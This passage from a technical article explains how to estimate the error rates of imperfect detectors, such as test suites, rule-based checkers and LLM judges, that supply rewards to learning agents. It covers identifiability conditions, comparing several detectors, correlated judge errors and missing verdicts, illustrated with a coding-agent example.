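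Suppose the company has equally many bugs of each type. Under Ordinary errors, the fixed bugs are 80% type A and 20% type B, and the unfixed bugs are the reverse. The fixed mix equals one quarter of the unfixed mix plus three quarters of pure type A, so mutual irreducibility fails. Under Certain outcomes, all fixed bugs are type A and all unfixed bugs are type B. The two groups share no bug type, so mutual irreducibility holds, and assuming it means choosing this explanation.

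Blanchard and colleagues prove that, whenever cases with verdict 1 and cases with verdict 0 have different distributions, exactly one explanation with positive J is mutually irreducible. This explanation has the most wrong labels and the widest separation between the true groups. They call this maximal denoising, because it attributes as much of the overlap to detector errors as the data allow. In the example, it gives the smallest possible J, 0.42.

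The condition holds exactly when the event's probability gets arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 across the cases. This is slightly weaker than requiring anchor points, since the outcome doesn't have to be certain in any single case. Suppose a measurement of each patch follows one bell curve among fixed bugs and another among unfixed bugs. If the curves are equally wide but have different centres, "fixed" is almost certain at one extreme and "not fixed" at the other, so the condition holds. If the curve for fixed bugs is wider, almost all bugs at both extremes are fixed, and no measurement makes "not fixed" almost certain, so the condition fails.

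Blanchard and colleagues offer a further argument for the rule. They consider procedures that pick an explanation for every possible pair of observed distributions, and they set three requirements. The procedure must treat the two classes alike, its answer must change continuously with the amount of noise, and it must recover the same true groups after a little of each is mixed into the other. Only the procedure that always picks the mutually irreducible explanation meets all three.

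This is a good argument for a consistent convention, but not evidence about a particular detector. Every data set has a mutually irreducible explanation, so no verdicts can refute the assumption. If the agent fixes 80% of type-A bugs and 20% of type-B bugs, the rule will give 100% and 0%.

The assumption is reasonable in their own application. Certain radiation detectors respond to both neutrons and gamma rays, and even a laboratory cannot collect a pure sample of either, but some pulses are unmistakably one or the other. The researchers labelled 3,000 pulses of each kind by the particle's time of flight and estimated that 1% of the gamma-ray labels and 6% of the neutron labels were wrong. Without true labels, they could check only that the estimates agreed with the known physics. The assumption is harder to justify for a coding agent. It is false if there is no recognisable kind of bug that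 the agent fixes almost every time, and we could not tell this from the verdicts.

### Several detectors with independent errors

A second or third detector adds data, and also the assumption that the detectors' verdicts are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the event happened, one detector's verdict gives no further information about another's. We can then compare the number of observed frequencies with the number of unknowns.

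| Data | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 3 |
| Two detectors | 3 | 5 |
| Three detectors | 7 | 7 |
| Two detectors on two populations | 6 | 6 |

Two detectors can produce four patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of the patterns sum to 1, so only three are free. The five unknowns are p and two error rates for each detector. Using two populations, such as type-A and type-B bugs, doubles the free frequencies to six but adds only one unknown, the second population's event rate, because the detectors have the same error rates in both.

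The useful new information is how often the detectors agree beyond what their separate pass rates predict. If the errors are independent and the two pass rates are q₁ and q₂, this excess is

P(both give verdict 1) − q₁q₂ = p(1 − p)J₁J₂

If a human reviewer approves 65% of the type-A patches and 35% of the type-B patches, the original four explanations predict different rates of joint approval.

| Explanation | Tests and reviewer both approve, type A | Tests and reviewer both approve, type B |
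|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests | 62.4% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary errors | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Certain outcomes | 49.4% | 11.9% |
| Inverted | 55.0% | 17.5% |

Under Certain outcomes, every type-A patch works, so the two verdicts are independent and the joint rate is 0.76 × 0.65. If either detector's approvals carry information about the truth within a type, the joint rate is higher. The company can now distinguish Ordinary errors from both Perfect tests and Certain outcomes. It still can't exclude Inverted, in which both detectors have negative J and the two minus signs cancel. It could do so if it knew that either detector has positive J.

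Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution, because some equations may repeat others. If the agent fixed both types of bug equally often, the second population would add no new equations. If the reviewer were stricter with type-B patches, there would be more unknowns than equations.

With three detectors, one population is enough. The excess for detectors 1 and 2 times the excess for 1 and 3, divided by the excess for 2 and 3, equals p(1 − p)J₁². The remaining equation comes from how often all three give verdict 1. The solution is unique except for the mirror image.

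A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal covers any number of outcomes. Write each detector's error matrix with one row per true outcome. Its Kruskal rank, as *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) defines it, is the largest number n such that every set of n rows is linearly independent. With k possible outcomes, all of which sometimes occur, the three matrices and the true distribution are identifiable, up to relabelling the outcomes, if

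rank₁ + rank₂ + rank₃ ≥ 2k + 2

For a yes-or-no event, the ranks must sum to at least 6. A detector has rank 2 if J is nonzero and rank 1 if J is zero, so all three detectors must carry some information about the event. A designer with more than three detectors can combine them into three groups and apply the theorem to those.

Liu and colleagues use Kruskal's result to let error rates differ between cases. They prove that three independent, identically distributed verdicts per case are necessary and sufficient to identify that case's error matrix. The three unknowns are p(x), α(x) and β(x). *InstanT* (2023) notes in its account of the proof that two verdicts have the same pass rate, so they give only two free frequencies. A third verdict raises the number of free frequencies to three, which matches the number of unknowns.

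To use this result, the company would need many attempts at the same kind of bug, with three verdicts on each attempt. A single finished patch cannot be the "case" because it either fixes the bug or doesn't, so p(1 − p) is zero and there is no excess agreement.

Conditional independence is a demanding assumption. In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) study images that carry several noisy labels. They prove that three labels identify the error rates for one of them if the other two are independent given its true value; without that independence, three labels are not enough. For example, the labels "blue" and "dolphin" may be independent once we know whether the image shows the sea.

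The coding example shows how shared errors can mislead. Suppose "Ordinary errors" is true, but the tests and the reviewer tend to accept the same bad patches. If their errors were independent, they would jointly approve 5% of bad patches and 67.5% of good ones. If they instead jointly approve 16.4% of bad patches and 73.9% of good ones, their joint approval rates are 62.4% for type A and 27.9% for type B, exactly the same as under "Perfect tests". The company would then wrongly conclude that its tests never err.

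A designer should therefore look for detectors that fail for different reasons. A test suite and a proof of correctness are a better pair than two language models with similar training. It also helps to study one detector separately. Li, Xia and colleagues prove that two noisy labels suffice if the relation between one of them and the truth is already known. Knowing that relation removes two of the five unknowns, which leaves three equations in three unknowns.

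### Chance in the event and chance in the detector

If the company has only its test suite, it might try to separate luck from error by repeating the task. Suppose the agent attempts the same type-A bug 1,000 times, starting afresh each time, and the company runs the suite once on each attempt. Under Ordinary errors, about 800 attempts succeed, and the tests pass 720 of these along with 40 of the 200 failures. Under Certain outcomes, all 1,000 attempts succeed, and the tests wrongly reject 240 of them. About 760 attempts pass in both cases.

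The order of the passes doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Under both, each attempt passes independently with probability 0.76, so any given sequence of verdicts has the same probability. Each new attempt has its own outcome and its own chance of detector error, and the verdict shows only their combined effect.

To separate variation in the outcomes from the detector's errors, the company has to hold one fixed and repeat the other. It could run the detector twice on each finished attempt. If the errors on the two runs are independent, both runs pass 65.6% of the attempts under Ordinary errors, 57.8% under Certain outcomes and 76% under Perfect tests.

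Running the detector twice works if its errors are random on each run, as with a sensor that has electrical noise. It fails for most test suites, because they repeat their mistakes on a rerun. Both runs would then pass on 76% of attempts whatever the true event rate, which is the same result as in Perfect tests.

### Errors that differ from case to case

All the single-detector results above hold only if the error rates are constant. If α and β can take any values for each type of bug, a pass rate of 76% is compatible with any fix rate from 0 to 100%.

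Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that this problem remains even under favourable conditions. They assume that α(x) + β(x) never exceeds some number ρ below 1, so J is positive in every case. They also assume that both outcomes have anchor points and that few cases lie very close to the one-half threshold.

The proof uses three kinds of case: the event is certain, the event is impossible, or the verdict is 1 exactly half the time. With ρ = 0.30, the event in the third kind of case may have probability 0.588, with a detector that misses 15% of events and never gives a false alarm. It may also have probability 0.412, with a detector that never misses an event and gives a false alarm in 15% of the cases where no event occurs. Both possibilities produce verdict 1 with probability 0.50. "More likely than not" is the right decision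 only under the first, and a wrong choice raises the error rate on these cases by about 18 percentage points. The anchor points, where the event is certain or impossible, reveal the detector's errors only at those points.

From this they derive that, for any method and any number of verdicts, there is a situation in which the expected error rate exceeds the best possible by at least ρ/16, or 1.9 percentage points when ρ = 0.30. Everitt and colleagues prove a related no-free-lunch theorem for reinforcement learners with corrupted rewards.

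Im and Grigas also show that training on the verdicts as if they were true causes a loss of at most 3ρ, plus a term that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Since both bounds are proportional to ρ, they conclude that more elaborate corrections bring no better guarantee unless the designer adds assumptions or clean labels. But the upper bound is 48 times the lower one, and at ρ = 0.30 it allows a loss of 90 percentage points. The theorem therefore shows that some error can remain however much data the learner has, but it gives little indication of how much error a real detector will cause.

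The construction does not apply when α(x) and β(x) are equal, the condition Menon and colleagues studied, because its two worlds need errors in only one direction. Researchers often assume constant error rates anyway. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* defends this assumption by noting that it has worked even where the noise may vary. But good average accuracy is a weaker requirement than a correct event rate, and a reward needs error rates that hold for whatever the learner does next.

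### Learning what raw feedback means

Sometimes the designer has no yes-or-no verdict. For example, a prosthetic arm user's nerve signals may differ depending on whether the arm did the right thing, but nobody has labelled which signals mean approval. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) ask in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* when a learner can work out such a hidden yes-or-no reward while learning how to act.

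Their main assumption is again conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the event happened, the feedback gives no further information about the situation or the action. The learner trains a decoder, a function that turns feedback into a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number as the reward. Under this assumption, any decoder behaves like a detector with constant error rates, and its J is its average output when the event happened minus its average output when it did not.

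The learner compares its policy with a baseline policy, such as choosing actions at random. The difference between their average decoded rewards is

J of the decoder × (p under the policy − p under the baseline)

The learner searches for the policy and decoder that together maximize this product. Subtracting the baseline also rules out the trivial solution of a decoder that always outputs 1, because its J is zero.

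The mirror image is again a second solution. If the decoder inverts the feedback and the policy does worse than the baseline, J and the other factor are both negative, so their product is positive.

Xie and colleagues settle the sign by requiring a baseline that succeeds rarely enough. Suppose there are ten actions, exactly one of which is right in each situation, so random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The correct solution can reach 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9, while the backwards one can reach only −1 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.1, so the larger value identifies the correct solution. With two actions, random choice succeeds half the time and both solutions can reach 0.5, so a random baseline can't settle the sign. The designer's knowledge that random behaviour usually fails settles the sign here, as the condition that J is positive did for the test suite.

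They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed which it was. It then saw a picture of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, but it wasn't told what the pictures meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it learned a policy that was right 82.2% of the time. A learner that received the true reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%. The experiment shows that the sign can be found, but it doesn't test how the method copes with an unreliable signal, because the feedback was unusually clean.

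Sorting the feedback into clusters would have worked in that experiment but doesn't work in general. Xie and colleagues imagine ten versions of the task. In version 3, for example, a right guess produces a picture of a 3 and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine digits at random. Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often in every version, and the learner can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means success. It has to see which pictures follow which actions in which situations.

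The method can fail badly if the feedback also depends on the action. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten situations and ten actions, where the right action has the same number as the situation. The feedback is the action's number, plus 1 if the action was right, with 11 wrapping round to 1. The ideal policy produces every number equally often, just as random behaviour does, so it scores zero with any decoder. A policy that always takes action 1 produces feedback 1 in 90% of cases. Paired with a decoder that rewards feedback 1, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is right only 10% of the time.

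They train a separate decoder for each action, so the feedback may depend on the action and the reward, but still not on the situation. For each action, this recovers the reward, except that 0 and 1 may be swapped. To tell whether they are swapped, the designer needs a baseline policy whose success rate with that action is clearly above or clearly below one half, and must know which. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) instead lets the feedback depend on the situation but not on the action, and it also needs an assumption that breaks the symmetry between 0 and 1.

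Noise in the feedback may also be correlated with the situation or the action. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) search for a decoder that makes conditional independence hold as nearly as possible. They penalise any information that the feedback still carries about the situation and action once the decoded reward is known, and they favour decoded rewards that depend on what the learner saw and did. Their method outperformed the original in experiments with noisy feedback. But if the true reward doesn't satisfy conditional independence, a decoder that does has found some other quantity. For example, if a user sighs more during difficult tasks, whatever the arm does, the learner could end up with a reward that tracks difficulty instead of success.

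## Measuring the detector's error rates

The verdicts of one detector are rarely enough to determine α and β, so a designer needs outside information to measure them. The table lists four ways to do this, from most to least trustworthy.

| Procedure | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the detector with clean labels | An expert's time for every case | The detector later judges different kinds of cases |
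| Compare several detectors | Running all of them on the same cases | The detectors make the same mistakes |
| Estimate from anchor points | Many verdicts and a trained model | No case has a certain outcome |
| Run the detector again on the same attempts | Extra runs | The detector repeats its mistakes |

### Auditing with clean labels

A clean label is a trusted finding of whether the event happened in one case. To audit its test suite, the company draws patches at random from the agent's current output. Engineers then establish whether each patch fixes the bug, without knowing whether the tests passed. They continue until they have 200 bad patches and 200 good ones. If the tests passed 40 of the bad patches, the estimate of α is 40/200 = 0.20, with a 95% interval of

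0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = 0.20 ± 0.055

If the tests failed 20 of the good patches, β is 0.10 ± 0.042. Halving either interval takes four times as many labels.

The formula gives an interval of zero width when the audit finds no errors, which is too narrow. A detector with no false alarms on 200 bad patches could still have an α of 1.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by adding one error and one correct verdict to each count.

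The company has to measure the miss rate as a share of all good patches, not of all failed ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, whereas the miss rate also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted. In the running example, 520 of 1,000 patches fail and 40 of those are good, so 7.7% of the failures are wrong. The miss rate is 10%, because there are 400 good patches in total.

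The company learns less from several patches for the same bug than from the same number of patches for different bugs. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question. With that correlation, 200 bad patches from 25 bugs give about as much information as 42 unrelated ones, and the interval for α widens to ±0.12. Labelling only one patch per bug avoids this.

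Clean labels can be wrong too. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, contain errors. If 5% of the patches that the engineers call bad actually work, the measured α will be 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.235 instead of 0.20.

### From the error rates to the event's rate

With both error rates in hand, the company can calculate p = (pass rate − α)/J. Lee and colleagues take this correction from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. They give the variance of the result as

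[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·α(1 − α)/m₀ + p²·β(1 − β)/m₁ ] / J²

Here q is the pass rate over n verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good patches. With unlimited verdicts, the first term disappears and the other two give (0.000288 + 0.000072)/0.49 = 0.00073, so the fix rate is 40% ± 5.3 points. With 1,000 verdicts, it is 40% ± 6.9 points.

Dividing by J² makes the interval grow quickly as J shrinks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares this correction with a method called PPI++, which starts from the clean labels instead. The company labels a random sample of patches, takes their fix rate, and adds

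λ × (pass rate of all patches − pass rate of the labelled sample)

The best weight λ is p(1 − p)J/[q(1 − q)], which goes to zero with J, so a useless detector gets no weight. The table shows both methods' 95% intervals with 400 labels and unlimited verdicts when the true fix rate is 40%. For the correction by J, the labelled patches are split evenly between good and bad.

| α | β | J | Correction by J | PPI++ |
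|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| 20% | 10% | 0.70 | ±5.3 points | ±3.5 points |
| 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | ±8.8 points | ±4.2 points |
| 40% | 30% | 0.30 | ±16 points | ±4.6 points |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 | ±50 points | ±4.8 points |

Averaging 400 random labels without using the detector gives ±4.8 points, which is slightly better than correcting by J for the running example's test suite. The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that when α and β are equal, the correction can beat the labels alone only if J exceeds about 0.71. They tested seven judging models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat the labels alone.

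The correction by J has the separate advantage of still working after the fix rate changes, as long as the error rates stay constant. Suppose the company collected its labels when the agent fixed 40% of bugs. The agent now fixes 60%, and the pass rate has risen to 62%. The correction gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60%, while PPI++ with the old labels gives 0.40 + 0.67 × 0.14, or about 49%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason.

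Fiedler shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison less accurate when the error rates differ between the models being compared. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points.

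Similar values of J don't guarantee an accurate comparison either. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction still gave a gap of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true gap was 0.3 points.

### Comparing detectors without clean labels

If clean labels are too expensive, the company can run several detectors on the same patches and estimate their error rates from the pattern of agreement. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard procedure in 1979.

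1. Give each patch a starting probability of being good, such as the share of detectors that passed it.
2. Use these probabilities in place of labels to estimate the overall fix rate and each detector's α and β.
3. Recompute each patch's probability, starting from the overall fix rate. A pass multiplies the odds that the patch is good by (1 − β)/α, which is 4.5 for the test suite. A failure multiplies them by β/(1 − α), which is 1/8.
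4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For a single population of patches, this requires three detectors with independent errors, as the previous section explained. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 how to do it with two detectors and two populations, if the event is more common in one population than in the other.

Suppose the company adds a judging model that has the same error rates as the test suite. Each detector passes 76% of type-A patches and 34% of type-B patches. Both detectors pass the same patch in 65.6% of type-A cases and 19.4% of type-B cases. The company can then solve for the unknowns:

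- The pass rates differ by 42 points, so J × (p_A − p_B) = 0.42 for both detectors.
- The joint pass rate exceeds the product of the separate pass rates by 0.0784 for each type. If the errors are independent, this excess is p(1 − p)J². So p(1 − p) is the same for both types, and since their fix rates differ, p_B = 1 − p_A.
- Dividing 0.0784 by 0.42² gives p_A(1 − p_A)/(2p_A − 1)² = 0.444, so p_A = 0.80. It follows that J = 0.42/0.60 = 0.70 and α = 0.34 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.20.

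The equation has a second solution, p_A = 0.20, which is the mirror image with negative J.

### Detectors that share a blind spot

Now suppose that about 10% of bad patches have a flaw that neither detector can find, perhaps that they handle only the inputs in the bug report. Both detectors pass all of these patches, and each independently passes about 11% of the other bad ones. Each detector still has an α of 0.20, but 11% of bad patches pass both, instead of the 4% expected from independent errors. The joint pass rates rise to 67% for type A and 25% for type B, which changes the result of the same calculation.

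| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α of each detector | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| β of each detector | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| J of each detector | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fix rate, type A | 80% | 82.5% |
| Fix rate, type B | 20% | 30% |

The agreement makes both detectors look better than they are. The estimates reproduce every observed frequency exactly, so the company can't detect the error from those frequencies. If the detectors share errors only on bad patches, the method understates α by the extra joint pass rate divided by the other detector's J, here 0.07/0.70 = 0.10. An audit of 200 bad patches would reveal the error, because the suite would pass about 40 of them instead of the 20 expected from the estimate.

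Judging models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of effective votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

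At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors.

Dawid and Skene's procedure for combining the panel's votes scored 70.7%, below a simple majority vote, although it did slightly better than the majority on another dataset. Choosing one judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect sentences on which people disagree, but Kohli found a similar number of effective votes, 1.99, on a task with definite answers.

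Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

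Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective size from 1.88 to 3.83. But the three judges from different companies had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Effective size measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel can score well on it while containing poor judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes, which means the designer still needs some clean labels.

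### Estimating from anchor points

With only one detector and no clean labels, the company can estimate the error rates from anchor points, the cases whose outcome is certain. The common method reads the rates off a model's most extreme predicted probabilities. *Dual T* (2020) explains why this is fragile. The method relies on the model's prediction for a single case, which can be far off because the model has to learn the detector's random errors as well as the pattern in the cases. *Dual T* replaces part of the calculation with counts of how often the model's predicted verdict matches the detector's actual verdict, but it still needs anchor points.

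A 2026 method averages over a group of cases instead. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* adapts a technique for classifiers that may decline to answer. To estimate α, the company would proceed as follows:

1. Split the patches and their verdicts into two halves.
2. Train a model on one half to score how likely a patch is to fail the tests.
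3. Rank the other half by score, and find the group at the top with the highest share of failures, subject to a minimum size.
4. Take the share of passes in this group as the estimate of α.

Repeating the steps for patches likely to pass gives β. Estimating a group average takes far less data than estimating the probability at a single point. If the probability depends on ten features and varies fairly smoothly, halving the worst-case error at a single point can take about 4,000 times as much data, while halving the random error of a group average takes four times as much.

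The paper proves a limit on the error that holds with any chosen probability, such as 95%. For a yes-or-no event, the limit is

(2/J) × (impurity + search error) + √(2 ln(2/0.05) / group size)

When the company estimates α, the impurity is the share of good patches in the purest group of the required size. The search error is how far the chosen group's pass rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. With 2,000 patches in the group, the last term is 0.061. If the purest group contains 5% good patches and the company finds it, the impurity adds as much as 0.143 to the limit when J = 0.70. The actual bias would be smaller, at 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035.

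A larger group gives a steadier estimate but is usually less pure, so the minimum size is a compromise. The guarantee also requires constant error rates, and the company cannot calculate the impurity from the verdicts. If the company can distinguish patches only by bug type, the new method and the common one both estimate α as 0.34 instead of the correct 0.20, however much data it has.

### Running the detector again

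The cheapest check is to run the detector twice on the same finished attempts and count how often the verdicts differ. If all of the test suite's errors were random and independent from run to run, the two runs would disagree on

2 × [p·β(1 − β) + (1 − p)·α(1 − α)] = 2 × [0.036 + 0.096] = 26.4%

of patches. Most suites repeat their errors and would show far less disagreement, so a low rate is a sign of consistency, not of accuracy.

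Many detectors have errors of both kinds. Suppose 15% of bad patches always pass, and each of the others has a 5.9% chance of passing on any run, so α is 0.20. Taking the majority of three runs lowers α to about 0.16, but more runs can't lower it below 0.15.

Kohli provides some indirect evidence about how consistent judging models are. Rewording the prompt, or adding randomness to the judges' answers, changed the number of effective votes only from 2.18 to 2.17. This suggests that the overlap between judges did not depend on one particular prompt or run, but Kohli did not measure how often a single judge contradicts itself.

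### Error rates of current detectors

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on mathematics answers from a reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but the share of correct answers they rejected reached 22% on one of the harder problem sets and exceeded 40% on general science questions.

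α can be above 1% even when 99% of accepted answers are correct. For example, if 80% of all answers are correct and the checker rejects 14% of those, α is 3.5%.

A checker's error rates depend heavily on how developers configure it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites of reference answers. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. An audit therefore has to use the exact configuration that will supply the reward.

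Judging models mostly err by passing wrong answers, as did the judge in the first section with α = 33.6% and β = 16.2%. Gupta and Joshi also report on a weak judge that applied written grading criteria, with false-alarm and miss rates of 10.3% and 6.8% in medicine, and 19.8% and 4.4% in science. Those rates come from comparing the judge with a panel of frontier models, so they leave out any mistakes that the judge and the panel share. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM is an exception, with far more misses than false alarms.

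Test suites tend to pass incomplete code. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed. On another set of programming tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of the programs on which the suites disagreed were wrong. Tests written by language models can instead reject correct code. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the tests a model had written to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

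### Auditing the current learner

Error rates measured on one learner may not hold for a better one. In the first section's example, from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B judged solutions to mathematics problems. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to detect, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

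A company that relied on an old audit could badly overestimate its new model's accuracy. Suppose it measured α = 0.32 on the weaker model, but α is 0.83 on the new one, and β is 0.10 for both. If the new model gets 60% of problems right, the judge will accept 87% of its answers. Correcting for the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.87 − 0.32)/0.58, or about 95%.

Miss rates also change. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject more correct solutions when the problem is hard. Gupta and Joshi put the miss rate in that study at 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. These judges' miss rate therefore rises as a learner moves on to harder problems. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers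 are harder to match.

These studies compare different models, and there is less evidence about a single learner during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the reward came from the learner's own majority answer, and its accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps. But in Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, the rewards for wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi still regard drift as a hypothesis for checkers with an answer key. They recommend measuring both error rates on the learner's own outputs at the start and end of training.

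Small audits can miss important changes in α. If α rises from 0.20 to 0.30, two audits of 200 bad patches each will show a statistically significant difference only about two times in three. Bad patches also become harder to find as the agent improves. Once it fixes 90% of bugs, engineers have to examine about 2,000 random patches to find 200 bad ones. If they can examine only 400, they will find about 40, and the interval for an α of 0.20 will be ±0.12.

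## When the detector often gives no verdict

Many detectors often give no verdict. A camera cannot see in the dark, and a reviewer has no time to check every patch. The designer has to decide what reward an attempt earns when there is no verdict. Counting it as a failure can teach the learner the wrong behaviour, even though this looks cautious.

Suppose a warehouse robot can search for dropped items in a dark area or a lit one, and a camera reports every pickup it sees. In the dark area the robot succeeds on 50% of attempts, but the camera sees only 20% of those pickups. In the lit area the robot succeeds on 30% of attempts and the camera sees every pickup.

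| | Dark area | Lit area |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pickups | 500 | 300 |
| Pickups the camera reports | 100 | 300 |
| Average reward if silence counts as 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The robot should search the dark area, but a learner with these rewards chooses the lit one and makes 200 fewer pickups in every 1,000 attempts.

If an event happens with probability p and the detector reports it with probability v (its visibility), the average reward is v·p. Missing verdicts therefore have the same effect as a miss rate of 1 − v, which is 80% in the dark area and zero in the lit one. The reward ranks the two areas wrongly because the miss rate depends on what the learner does. The dark area would rank higher only if the camera saw more than 60% of the pickups there.

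### Dividing by visibility

If the designer knows v, they can fix the problem by giving a reward of 1/v for each reported event. The reward for a reported pickup in the dark area is then 5, so the average reward there is 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. In the lit area, the reward for a pickup is still 1 and the average is still 0.30.

The correction makes the rewards noisier. The variance of the reward for one attempt is p/v − p², which is 2.25 in the dark area, compared with 0.25 if the camera saw everything. The designer therefore needs nine times as many attempts to get an equally precise average, and would need 99 times as many at a visibility of 2%.

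Engineers could measure v by staging pickups. If they stage 200 in the dark area and the camera reports 40, v is 0.20 ± 0.055, and the robot's success rate there is between 39% and 69%. This range is wide, but all of it is above the lit area's 30%. The method works only if the staged pickups resemble the robot's own.

Without such a measurement, we can estimate only the product v·p from the reports. A visibility of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.5 give 0.10, and so do a visibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.2. We can't tell these two cases apart from the reports, but the dark area is the better choice only in the first.

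### Silence that looks like a 0

This camera logs only pickups, so an attempt with no entry may be a failure or a success the camera missed. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a medical example. Doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only positive results, so a record with no result may belong to a healthy patient or to an ill one whose result nobody stored.

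A better camera would log "pickup", "no pickup" or "too dark". The designer could then leave out the dark images and average the rest, without measuring v separately. If half the attempts in the dark area succeed and 80% of images there are too dark regardless of the outcome, 1,000 attempts give 100 reports of "pickup" and 100 of "no pickup", which is the correct success rate of 50%.

Leaving out silent attempts works only if silence is equally likely whether or not the event happened. Suppose the camera reports 20% of the pickups but 40% of the failures, perhaps because a successful robot drives off sooner. The log now has 100 pickups and 200 failures, and the estimate falls to 33%. Nothing in the log reveals the mistake, because a camera that reported 30% of all attempts would produce the same figures if the true rate were 33%. A designer who assumes nothing about the 700 silent attempts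 can conclude only that the success rate is between 10% and 80%.

Missing and wrong verdicts can also occur together. Suppose the coding company's test machine crashes on 20% of runs, whatever the patch, and the log records each crash as a failed test. The pass rate drops from 48% to 38.4%, as if the suite had α = 0.16 and β = 0.28. If the log marks crashes separately, the company can exclude those runs and use the original error rates to correct the 48% pass rate among the rest.

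### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Machine-learning researchers have studied the first kind of camera as the problem of learning from positive and unlabelled examples. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) starts with a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Biologists had listed over 4,000 proteins that belong in it, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't, so every other protein is unlabelled. Elkan and Noto checked 4,906 unlabelled records by hand and found that 348 belonged in the database.

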